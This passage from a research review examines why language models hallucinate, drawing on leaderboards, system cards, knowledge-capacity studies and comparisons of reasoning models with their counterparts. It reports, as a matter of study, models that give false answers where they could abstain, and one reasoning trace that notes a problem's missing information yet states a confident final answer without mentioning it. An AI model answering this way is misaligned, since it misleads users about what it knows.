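Many of the statements counted as R1's errors were true. One article named the two hosts of the television programme *Weekly Idol*, and R1's summary described it as a South Korean programme, which is correct but absent from the article. Another article said police had found unspecified plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 wrote that they had found cannabis. Vectara calls such additions benign hallucinations when general knowledge or common sense supports them. They count as errors because the task was to summarise the article, and a business that needs a faithful record of a contract may not want any additions, even correct ones.

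Five human annotators checked 50 pairs of summaries that Vectara had picked because HHEM flagged one model's summary but not the other's. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. Of these, 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's were benign (harmless additions), which left 13 and 12 more serious ones. Because of how the pairs were picked, these counts do not give error rates for all summaries. Within this sample, benign hallucinations accounted for almost all of the difference between the models.

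The same sample helps explain why the detectors disagreed. HHEM's verdicts matched the annotators' on 88% of R1's summaries. A general-purpose language model with a simple prompt matched them on 14% and missed most of the benign additions. Vectara presents this as a reason to use HHEM, which it sells. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a later paper about the company's leaderboards, acknowledges limitations in existing detectors and introduces a language-model judge that uses human-annotated examples.

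A small reasoning model could do very well on this kind of task. A copy of Vectara's old leaderboard from August 2025, kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists o3-mini at its high reasoning setting with a hallucination rate of 0.8%, among the lowest listed. It summarised every article, whereas its low rate on the questions about people came largely from refusing to answer. A model with less stored knowledge may have an advantage here, since it has fewer true facts to add to a summary.

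In late 2025, Vectara moved to a harder test with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. In the new prompt, Vectara tells models not to infer anything or use their own knowledge. The hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and the larger gpt-oss model all had rates above 10%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest at 3.3%. These models differ in much more than reasoning, so the ranking can't show how reasoning training affected any of them.

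### Whether search closes the gap between sizes

If small models make false claims because they lack facts, access to a search engine should help them more than it helps large models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that allows this comparison, in which three sizes of the GPT-5 reasoning model answered prompts from two public collections. LongFact contains prompts for detailed answers about broad concepts or particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore contains prompts for biographies of notable people.

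OpenAI's o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, and other copies of o3 checked them in batches of ten using a browser. The results below come from two charts in OpenAI's card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Each cell gives the share of claims that were false, first with browsing disabled and then with it enabled.

| Model | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore biographies |
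|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

On biographies, o4-mini's error rate was 13.5 points higher than o3's without search, but slightly lower with it. This would be expected if o4-mini's errors come from a lack of world knowledge, which is OpenAI's explanation. On questions about concepts, which depend less on facts about individual people, o4-mini had a lower error rate than o3 even without search.

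The results for GPT-5 are less clear. On biographies, search reduced the gap between the full and nano models from 4.1 points to 1.1, but nano's error rate remained about twice the full model's. On objects, the ratio between their error rates rose slightly with search. Nano may search less often or read the results less well, but OpenAI does not report how often each model searched.

If the gap shrinks when models can search, that does not prove that missing knowledge was the whole cause, either. A model that can't recall a birthplace can abstain or guess. Search would supply the birthplace, so the errors would disappear whether the underlying problem was the missing fact or the readiness to guess.

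A model that lacks facts can still avoid false claims by leaving out what it doesn't know. On SimpleQA without search, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and o4-mini 24%, so the two could recall about the same amount. Yet o4-mini's error rate on biographies without search was ten times that of gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the SimpleQA questions and o4-mini on only 1%. On biographies, gpt-5-thinking-mini also matched the error rate of the full gpt-5-thinking, although the full model answered 55% of the SimpleQA questions correctly.

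GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model without reasoning training. Without search, 5.6% of its claims in biographies were false, less than a quarter of o3's rate, even though o3 answered more SimpleQA questions correctly. o3's rate fell to about GPT-4o's level only when it used search.

These charts do not include the number of claims per answer, so the newer models might have lower error rates because they write shorter or vaguer biographies. OpenAI did count claims in a separate test on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, shown in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. There, gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response, with errors in 4.5% of its claims, while o3 averaged 7.7, with errors in 12.7%. Slightly shorter answers can't account for so large an improvement, but OpenAI did not publish these counts for the mini and nano models.

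The automatic grading adds further uncertainty. In the ChatGPT test, human checkers agreed with OpenAI's grader on 75% of claims, and the company believes that the grader was usually right when they disagreed. Differences of a few tenths of a point between the GPT-5 models are too small to interpret. OpenAI's rates are also not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, although both used biography prompts from FActScore. Chen and colleagues found that 60% of V3's claims were not supported by the evidence, over ten times the rate of false claims that OpenAI found for GPT-4o. The studies tested different models and also used different rules for counting claims, since a claim for which VeriScore finds no support is not necessarily false.

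## How model size limits the facts a model can recall

Web search removed o4-mini's disadvantage against o3 on biographies. Without search, a model has only its stored knowledge, and a small model can store less.

### Why facts compress badly

A model that has learned to add can add pairs of numbers that never appeared in its training text. Learning a person's birthplace, by contrast, helps it answer only one question, however that question is worded. The model can rarely work out a birthplace from other facts, though nationality and surname may narrow the options.

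Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates how much information a model must still store about a fact after narrowing it to the plausible answers. A university's founding year could be any of about 500 years. Picking one takes about 9 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. A model has to store those 9 bits separately for every university.

If facts resist compression, better training methods should help small models catch up in reasoning but not in recall. Li, of Pine AI, tested this on 100 downloadable models released between September 2023 and June 2026. For models of a given size, scores on a set of factual questions rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is not distinguishable from zero. Scores on SimpleQA, another factual test, rose by only 0.03 points a month, although just ten models had published results. By contrast, scores on the science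 test GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month. A small model from 2026 can therefore reason much better than one from 2023 while recalling about as many facts.

### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models can store, using generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. (Yuanzhi Li is not the Li of the 2026 paper.) Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They drew nearly all of these details at random, so they could calculate how many bits the biographies contained, and a model could not infer a person's university from the birth city. They trained models from scratch on the biographies alone and used each model's accuracy to calculate how much it must have stored.

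The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Compressing each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce this capacity, but compressing to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Irrelevant text reduced capacity much more. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts presented 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts presented 1,000 times. Labelling the useful passages, as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to a factor of two.

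Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They used random data, which contains no patterns to learn, so a model could reproduce it only by memorising it. Their models had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels and much smaller models. Capacity per parameter evidently depends on the task and the training, and random data is a poor substitute for facts that a model must recall to answer a question.

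The figure of 2 bits allows a rough comparison between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion:

- 8 billion × 2 = 16 billion bits
- 70 billion × 2 = 140 billion bits

The random details in each invented biography take about 47 bits, including 16 for the birth date. Not counting the people's names, the smaller model could hold about 340 million biographies and the larger one about 3 billion.

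In practice, both totals are upper bounds. A real model also needs parameters for grammar, programming and reasoning. Its training text mentions most people far fewer than 1,000 times and contains a lot of junk.

Even so, something besides storage capacity must also limit the smaller model. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit within the model's 16-billion-bit capacity. Yet the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Yao and colleagues tested answered only 7.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly. The more likely obstacle is that training presented many of the facts too rarely for a model of that size to retain them.

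### Recall by size and frequency

Li measured recall in real models with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, and later removed 89 that were ambiguous or faulty. A language model wrote most of the easy questions. Most of the hard ones came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists' publications.

Across 93 downloadable models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the average score closely followed

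score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(N),

where the score is a percentage and N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size therefore added about 16 points. The formula predicts 38.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 53.5% for one with 70 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 models of those sizes scored 39.2% and 52.2%.

The next table shows where the larger Llama model gained.

| Tier | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
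|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 96% | 99% |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 51% | 81% |
| 4 | Research field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel | 26% | 57% |
| 5 | Founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine | 3% | 22% |
| 6 | Research field of the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt | 1% | 5% |
| 7 | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies | 1% | 2% |

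Both models could answer the easiest questions and neither could answer the hardest, so the difference appears mainly in tiers 3 to 5. This explains how a model with nearly nine times the capacity can score only 13 points higher. A test that samples mostly famous facts, or only facts too obscure for either model, will make size look unimportant.

The way Li built the set probably exaggerates the effect of size. Li used six reference models of increasing capability to set each question's tier, and dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not. Li also excluded from the formula some models that refused unusually often or that later training had damaged. However, no Llama model served as a reference, and scores on SimpleQA, whose questions were not filtered this way, followed size almost as closely in the ten models with published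 results.

Scores in the hardest tiers are also noisy. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, with 268 million parameters, scored 12% in tier 7, six times the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, though it is very unlikely to have stored more facts about obscure hills and researchers. Li attributes part of the tier 7 scores to lucky or partly informed guesses, and the scoring gives half a point for naming a researcher's field without any supporting detail.

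Outsiders can't count how often a fact appeared in most models' training text, so Li used substitutes such as citation counts. Across 140 models, the average recognition rate was 7% for researchers with fewer than 100 citations, 38% for those with 1,000 to 4,999, and 59% for those with at least 10,000. Citations and a related measure of publication record explained only about 35% of the variation between researchers. People whose names were attached to widely used software were recognized much more often than their citations would suggest, presumably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names.

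Models recall some facts about famous subjects less reliably than others. For institutions and places covered in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For those in five editions or fewer, the rates were 30% and 26%. Thousands of pages may name a famous bridge without mentioning the year it opened. Models also gave a wrong year for between 37% and 47% of founding-year questions, but a wrong city for fewer than 1% of questions about capitals.

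### The two gpt-oss models

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a comparison of sizes within one family. They share a general design and a training recipe, but the larger has 5.6 times as many total parameters. Total parameters are the relevant count, rather than the much smaller number used for each token, because among mixture-of-experts models total size explained 67% of the variation in Li's scores, while the number used per token explained only 41%.

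OpenAI tested both models without web access and reported o4-mini's results alongside.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 15.5% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 35.6% | 36.1% |

OpenAI gave the same explanation it had given for o4-mini in April 2025, that smaller models know less and hallucinate more. The accuracy figures support the claim that smaller models know less, since on both tests gpt-oss-20b correctly answered at most about half as many questions as gpt-oss-120b.

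o4-mini scored 65.0% on Li's questions, compared with 56.4% for gpt-oss-120b and 43.5% for gpt-oss-20b, which is some outside evidence that it stores more facts than either. By the formula above, 65.0% is typical of a downloadable model with roughly 370 billion parameters, give or take a factor of about three. A model with unusually good training data could reach the same score with fewer parameters.

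The hallucination rates follow accuracy less closely because they also depend on how often a model abstains. If accuracy and hallucination rate are both shares of all questions, gpt-oss-20b abstained on 31% of the PersonQA questions and gpt-oss-120b on 21%. The smaller model answered 14 percentage points fewer questions correctly, but because it abstained more often, its hallucination rate was only 4 points higher. Compared with o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b was 6 points less accurate, and its hallucination rate was 13 points higher. More than half of that 13-point gap arose because gpt-oss-120b abstained less often, which a difference in knowledge does not explain by itself.

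The two gpt-oss models probably differ in more than size. According to OpenAI, training the smaller one took almost ten times fewer GPU-hours, though it uses only about 30% fewer parameters for each token. This gap suggests that the smaller model was also trained on less text, in which case each fact appeared fewer times during its training. OpenAI says only that it trained the models on trillions of tokens.

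### How much the training data matters

After the release, many users complained that the gpt-oss models knew less than other models of similar size, especially about popular subjects outside science and programming. Some suspected that OpenAI had trained them largely on text written by other models. One user compared gpt-oss-20b's SimpleQA score of 6.7% with the 10% to 12% scored by two slightly larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B. OpenAI describes the training data as focused on "STEM, coding, and general knowledge" but doesn't give proportions. If the users are right, the low scores reflect OpenAI's choice of training data as well as the models' size.

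The following scores from Li allow a check against other models with between 20 and 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | All tiers | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 | 43.5% | 64% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 24 | 48.9% | 81% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 46.5% | 64% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 | 51.8% | 84% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 30 | 54.0% | 90% | 54% |
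| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 | 45.2% | 67% | 31% |
| Qwen3 30B | 30 | 44.8% | 76% | 33% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 32 | 41.5% | 61% | 27% |

The overall scores give the complaint little support. The formula predicts 45.2% for a model the size of gpt-oss-20b, less than two points above its actual score, and 57.1% for one the size of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 56.4%. Both models therefore recalled slightly less than average for their size, but the gap was far smaller than the tenfold shortfall one user alleged.

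gpt-oss-20b looks worse in some of the individual comparisons. Mistral Small has only about 15% more parameters but scored nearly twice as high in tier 4, where size usually makes the most difference. Li's questions may also miss the subjects that users complained about. About a quarter of them concern computer scientists, and a model trained with a focus on science and programming could do relatively well on those. A fair test of the complaint would need many more questions about films, sport and music.

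The table provides stronger evidence that size alone does not determine a model's score. GLM-4.7 Flash scored 12.5 points higher than OLMo 3.1 32B, which is slightly larger. By Li's formula, a gap that large would require a roughly sixfold increase in size. Training data is one possible cause, but the developers also used different training methods, and some models ran with reasoning and others without it. Frequent abstention also lowers a model's score here, since an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer.

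The gpt-oss models may also recall fewer facts because OpenAI stores most of their parameters at 4.25 bits each, close to the level at which Allen-Zhu and Li saw capacity fall to 0.7 bits per parameter. But Allen-Zhu and Li compressed their models after training, whereas OpenAI did part of the training with compressed parameters, which may have prevented much of the loss.

### Missing knowledge and false answers

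A small model gives fewer correct answers because it can recall fewer facts, but that shortage does not explain why it gives a false answer instead of abstaining. Both o3-mini and MiniCPM5-1B gave false answers to most of the questions they could not answer correctly.

o4-mini's own results show how far the two can come apart. Between the system card of April 2025 and the gpt-oss model card of that August, its hallucination rate on PersonQA fell from 48% to 36.1%, while its accuracy barely changed. OpenAI does not explain the drop. If the rates are shares of all questions, o4-mini abstained on about 16% of them in the first test and 28% in the second. It answered as many questions correctly as before and gave a quarter fewer false answers.

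Differences between models can be far larger. Li calculated the error rate when not correct for the three hardest tiers. In those tiers, 259 of the original 600 questions explicitly told the model to say so if it did not know the person. The rate was between 89% and 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and averaged 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. Among OpenAI's models, it was 98% to 99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which have no reasoning training, but 3% to 4% for the small reasoning models GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano.

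GPT-4.1 answered about half of the questions in those tiers correctly and got nearly all the rest wrong. GPT-5 nano answered only about 2% correctly, but it abstained so often that it gave false answers to no more than about 4%.

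## What reasoning training changes when size stays the same

A reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart have the same number of parameters and were pre-trained on the same text, so size can't explain a difference between them. Comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 nano can't show why one guesses and the other abstains, because they differ in size, training data and much else besides reasoning.

### Choosing the counterpart

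Testers can compare a reasoning model with a base model, which has only been pre-trained. A base model only continues text, so testers usually show it a few answered questions before the one they want answered. This comparison also includes the effects of instruction tuning, the further training that normally turns a base model into a chat assistant. For this reason, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), a study of distillation, compares DeepSeek's distilled models only with instruction-tuned ones.

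Some models have a setting that switches between reasoning and answering directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) notes that comparing the two modes holds stored knowledge fixed, because both use the same parameters. The comparison shows the effect of writing a reasoning trace, but not how reasoning training changed the parameters.

### Accuracy before and after reasoning training

Yao and colleagues tested 12 pairs on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the counterpart and then for the reasoning model.

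| Training | Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B | Same model, reasoning off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL alone | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
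| RL alone | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL alone | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Imitation alone | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Imitation alone | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Imitation alone | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Imitation alone | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
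| Imitation alone | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with SFT and then RL answered more questions correctly on both tests, including the one with 9 billion parameters. Among the models trained with RL alone, five of the six scores fell, and MiMo answered about two-thirds fewer TriviaQA questions correctly. The distilled models had mixed results on the individual tests, but each one's average across the two tests fell, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

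Some of the SimpleQA changes are too small to interpret. GLM-4-Z1-32B's gain of 0.6 points is about 26 more correct answers out of 4,326, which could easily be chance. The TriviaQA changes are more reliable because that test had four times as many questions.

The Llama models allow a rough comparison of the effects of size and training. Before distillation, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 10.9 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA and 14.7 points higher on SimpleQA. Distillation lowered the smaller model's TriviaQA score by more than the 10.9-point gap, but lowered its SimpleQA score by less than a quarter of the 14.7-point gap.

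The smaller model also lost more than the larger one in both distilled families. The average fell by 9.6 points for the small Llama model and 2.0 for the large one, and by 2.8 points for the small Qwen2.5 model and 1.7 for the large one. Small models may be more vulnerable to this kind of training, but the evidence is limited to two families, and the Llama models come from different releases.

### How well the pairs match

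The comparisons behind the gains from SFT followed by RL are weaker than they appear in the table. DeepSeek-V3-Base was too expensive for Yao and colleagues to run, so they compared R1 with the chat version of V3. The starting model for GLM-4-Z1-9B is not public, so they compared it with another GLM model of the same size. The GLM pair is the best evidence that a small model can gain from reasoning training, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of that training.

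Both modes of Qwen3-32B had already had reasoning training, so its gain shows the benefit of writing a trace. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with its base model, and that difference includes the effect of any chat training.

Most of the models trained by RL alone or imitation alone are also compared with base models. Yao and colleagues make the comparison fairer by putting the same three example questions and answers in both models' prompts. But after seeing these examples, a base model will tend to answer the next question, whereas a model with chat training might decline. A difference between the two models can therefore reflect a change in how often the model answers as well as a change in recall.

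The three training routes differ in more than the order of SFT and RL. The models trained with both are finished products, and DeepSeek included material other than reasoning when it trained R1. Developers who used RL alone mostly wanted to improve performance on mathematics and other problems with checkable answers. General training material might explain the better results just as well as the combination of SFT and RL does. Yao and colleagues did not train any models themselves and acknowledge that they could not control the training data.

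### What the accuracy scores leave out

Accuracy alone can't show how often these models hallucinated, because a response that isn't correct may be either incorrect or not attempted. Yao and colleagues used another copy of Qwen3-32B to sort responses into these three groups, following instructions from SimpleQA, but they do not report how many were not attempted.

A model that gained accuracy may also have given more false answers, as o3 did compared with o1 on SimpleQA. The claim that SFT followed by RL reduces hallucination therefore can't be confirmed without the missing counts of false answers.

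#### Repetition and contradictory answers

Some of the errors come from the reasoning trace itself. Yao and colleagues describe two patterns, which they call flaw repetition and think-answer mismatch.

In flaw repetition, the model keeps rewording the same mistaken idea, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented line about life being "a game of fear" and never gave a final answer. Yao and colleagues count this as a hallucination, although a user shown only the final answer would have seen no false statement.

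In think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the reasoning trace. For example, a distilled Qwen model tentatively settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers in its trace, but then answered Fred Hager. The paper lists Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so both names were wrong.

Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check three models' wrong answers for these patterns. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that contained each pattern.

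| Model | Training | Repetition, SimpleQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | 5.6% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL alone | 17.8% | 4.6% | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitation alone | 9.7% | 1.0% | 17.9% | 1.7% |

These patterns explain only part of the drop in accuracy. DeepMath-Zero failed to answer 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and at most 19% of those failures showed either pattern. Even if the model had answered every question in that 19% correctly, it would have recovered about 12 of the 20 percentage points it lost.

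The models compared across training routes also differ in size. The one with the fewest loops has more than four times as many parameters as each of the other two. (The description of the method lists the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, but the results list the 7-billion one.) A fair comparison would use models of the same size from each route.

### Consistency and calibration

A model that gives the same answer every time should be right more often than one that keeps changing its answer. Yao and colleagues used this idea to measure calibration on TriviaQA. They asked each model every question ten times, took the most common answer, and used the share of responses that matched it as the model's confidence. If eight of the ten responses named the same person, the confidence was 80%.

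They then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A score of 0 means confidence matches accuracy in every group. We calculated the counterparts' figures for the last three rows from the differences the paper gives.

| Reasoning model | Training | Counterpart's ECE | Reasoning model's ECE |
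|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL alone | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | Imitation alone | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitation alone | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by RL improves calibration and that either stage alone harms it. The Qwen3-14B result supports the claim about single stages well, but the distilled Qwen model's calibration error rose by only 0.015 and ended up almost the same as GLM-4-Z1-32B's. GLM improved partly because its base model was more poorly calibrated than the others. These figures are also based on the consistency of repeated answers, so they do not show whether a user can trust a model's stated confidence of 90%.

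#### A table that can't support its claim

A poorly calibrated model might still contain a usable signal of its own uncertainty. To look for one, Yao and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal state at the end of a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. They report that probes became less accurate after RL alone or imitation alone, and infer that this training destroyed some of the information about uncertainty.

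The published numbers do not appear to be probe accuracies, because nine of the ten are identical to the models' own accuracy on TriviaQA. For example, the small Llama model's reported probe accuracy is 63.2% before distillation and 47.2% after, exactly the shares of TriviaQA questions it answered correctly. The exception is MiMo's base model, which has a reported probe accuracy of 53.9% and a TriviaQA accuracy of 45.4%.

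Some of the numbers are also implausible as probe accuracies. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered 15.5% of the questions correctly, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right about 84.5% of the time, but the table lists the probe's accuracy as 15.5%. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the wrong figures into the table. Unless a later version of the paper corrects it, the table is not evidence that reasoning training removes a model's internal uncertainty.

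### Whether the training erases facts

Yao and colleagues tested whether heavy retraining, which can overwrite what a model has learned, explained lower accuracy. They measured how far the average parameter had moved from its value in the base model. GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters had moved nearly 300 times as far as DeepMath-Zero's, yet GLM gained 2.7 points on TriviaQA while DeepMath-Zero lost 20.1. The two distilled models in this comparison fell between them.

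The amount of change does not predict the damage. The paper's conclusion still suggests that unusually small changes might explain hallucination, but a comparison of four models from different families can't establish that either.

Measuring how far parameters moved also doesn't show what the changes did. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compares models' internal representations, the patterns of numbers they produce while processing text. An instruction-tuned model's representations stayed very close to the base model's, with an average similarity of 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for answers. The distilled model's averages were 0.808 and 0.892, and it recalled facts less well. Even so, imitation may disrupt access to facts without deleting them.

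Two other studies fit that interpretation. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines models fine-tuned for a specialist subject. For one model, the share of TriviaQA answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. The model could apparently still recognise correct answers in the multiple-choice tests, but those tests covered different facts from TriviaQA, and the training did not involve reasoning traces.

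*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares a reasoning model from the Ministral family with a fine-tuned version of the base model. Each model answered 1,000 questions ten times. Both produced the right fact at least once for 786 questions, only the reasoning model did for 22, and only the fine-tuned base model did for 51. There was only one question for which the fine-tuned base model produced the fact every time and the reasoning model never did. Most of the differences were in facts that the models recalled some of the time.

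If fine-tuning mainly makes uncertain facts harder to retrieve, the effect should be larger in small models, because more of their knowledge is uncertain. None of these studies tested that prediction across model sizes.

### Results that point the other way

Not everyone agrees that SFT followed by RL helps. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found that R1 did worse than V3 on three other tests, and that the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than its instruction-tuned counterpart.

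| Test | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Llama-3.1-8B → distilled version |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 53.0% → 45.2% | 26.4% → 8.8% |
| HaluEval-QA | 70.6% → 51.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% |
| HalluQA | 59.1% → 51.1% | 12.2% → 4.6% |

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and HalluQA tests truthfulness in Chinese. Both use another language model to judge whether each answer is truthful. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, so R1 could recall more of them than V3 and still make more false statements. Chen and colleagues found that R1 had lower precision than V3 in long answers, which fits this pattern.

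The HaluEval-QA results are harder to interpret. The model sees two candidate answers and must decide which is correct, so random guessing would score about 50%. The distilled model scored 14.6%, which ignorance alone can't explain. It may have failed to give a clear choice, or may have favoured the false answer for some other reason. The Llama model without reasoning training also scored well below chance, so this test probably measures more than knowledge of the facts.

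Li and Ng also compared their smallest distilled models with general Qwen2.5 models. *Hán Dān Xué Bù* instead compares the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions with Qwen's specialised mathematics models. Some of the gap that Li and Ng attribute to reasoning training may therefore come from the earlier mathematics specialisation. The Llama pair does not have this problem.

Hu and colleagues, including Yao, leave this dispute open. Settling it would require measuring both false answers and abstentions for the same model pairs on the same questions.

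### Unanswerable questions

A shortage of facts can't explain why a model answers a question that has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. Some are about the future, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false assumption, depend on personal opinion or leave out necessary information. The sets also include answerable questions, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

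Abstention has a broader definition here than on SimpleQA. A model abstains if it says it doesn't know, asks for clarification or corrects a false assumption in the question. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

Kirichenko and colleagues paired two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The reasoning models were DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama and s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5 32B. Both learned to reason by imitation.

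| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

Both reasoning models became slightly more accurate but abstained much less often. The average decline in abstention was 24 percentage points, which the paper's summary reports as 24%. In relative terms, the distilled Llama abstained on about 30% fewer unanswerable questions than before reasoning training, and s1.1 on about 39% fewer.

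In Yao and colleagues' tests, the same distilled Llama lost only two points of accuracy on average, but AbstentionBench shows that its readiness to answer changed much more.

Model size made almost no difference to abstention recall. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 66%, 64% and 68%. The drop after reasoning training was at least five times the 4-point gap between the best and worst of these models.

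#### Doubts in the trace

Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the unanswerable questions by removing essential information from mathematics and science problems. One problem was to find how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, without the ladder's length or the speed of its base. In its trace, s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing. It tried 5 metres, then 6, and worked backwards from the multiple-choice options. Its final answer was 6√2 metres per second, with no mention of the missing information.

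The reasoning models' traces often contained such doubts that did not reach the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. This finding conflicts with the idea that reasoning training destroys information about uncertainty, although recognizing unsolvable problems is a different test from recalling obscure facts.

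When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning trace from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention recall stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Instructions describing when to abstain raised abstention in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

#### How far the result extends

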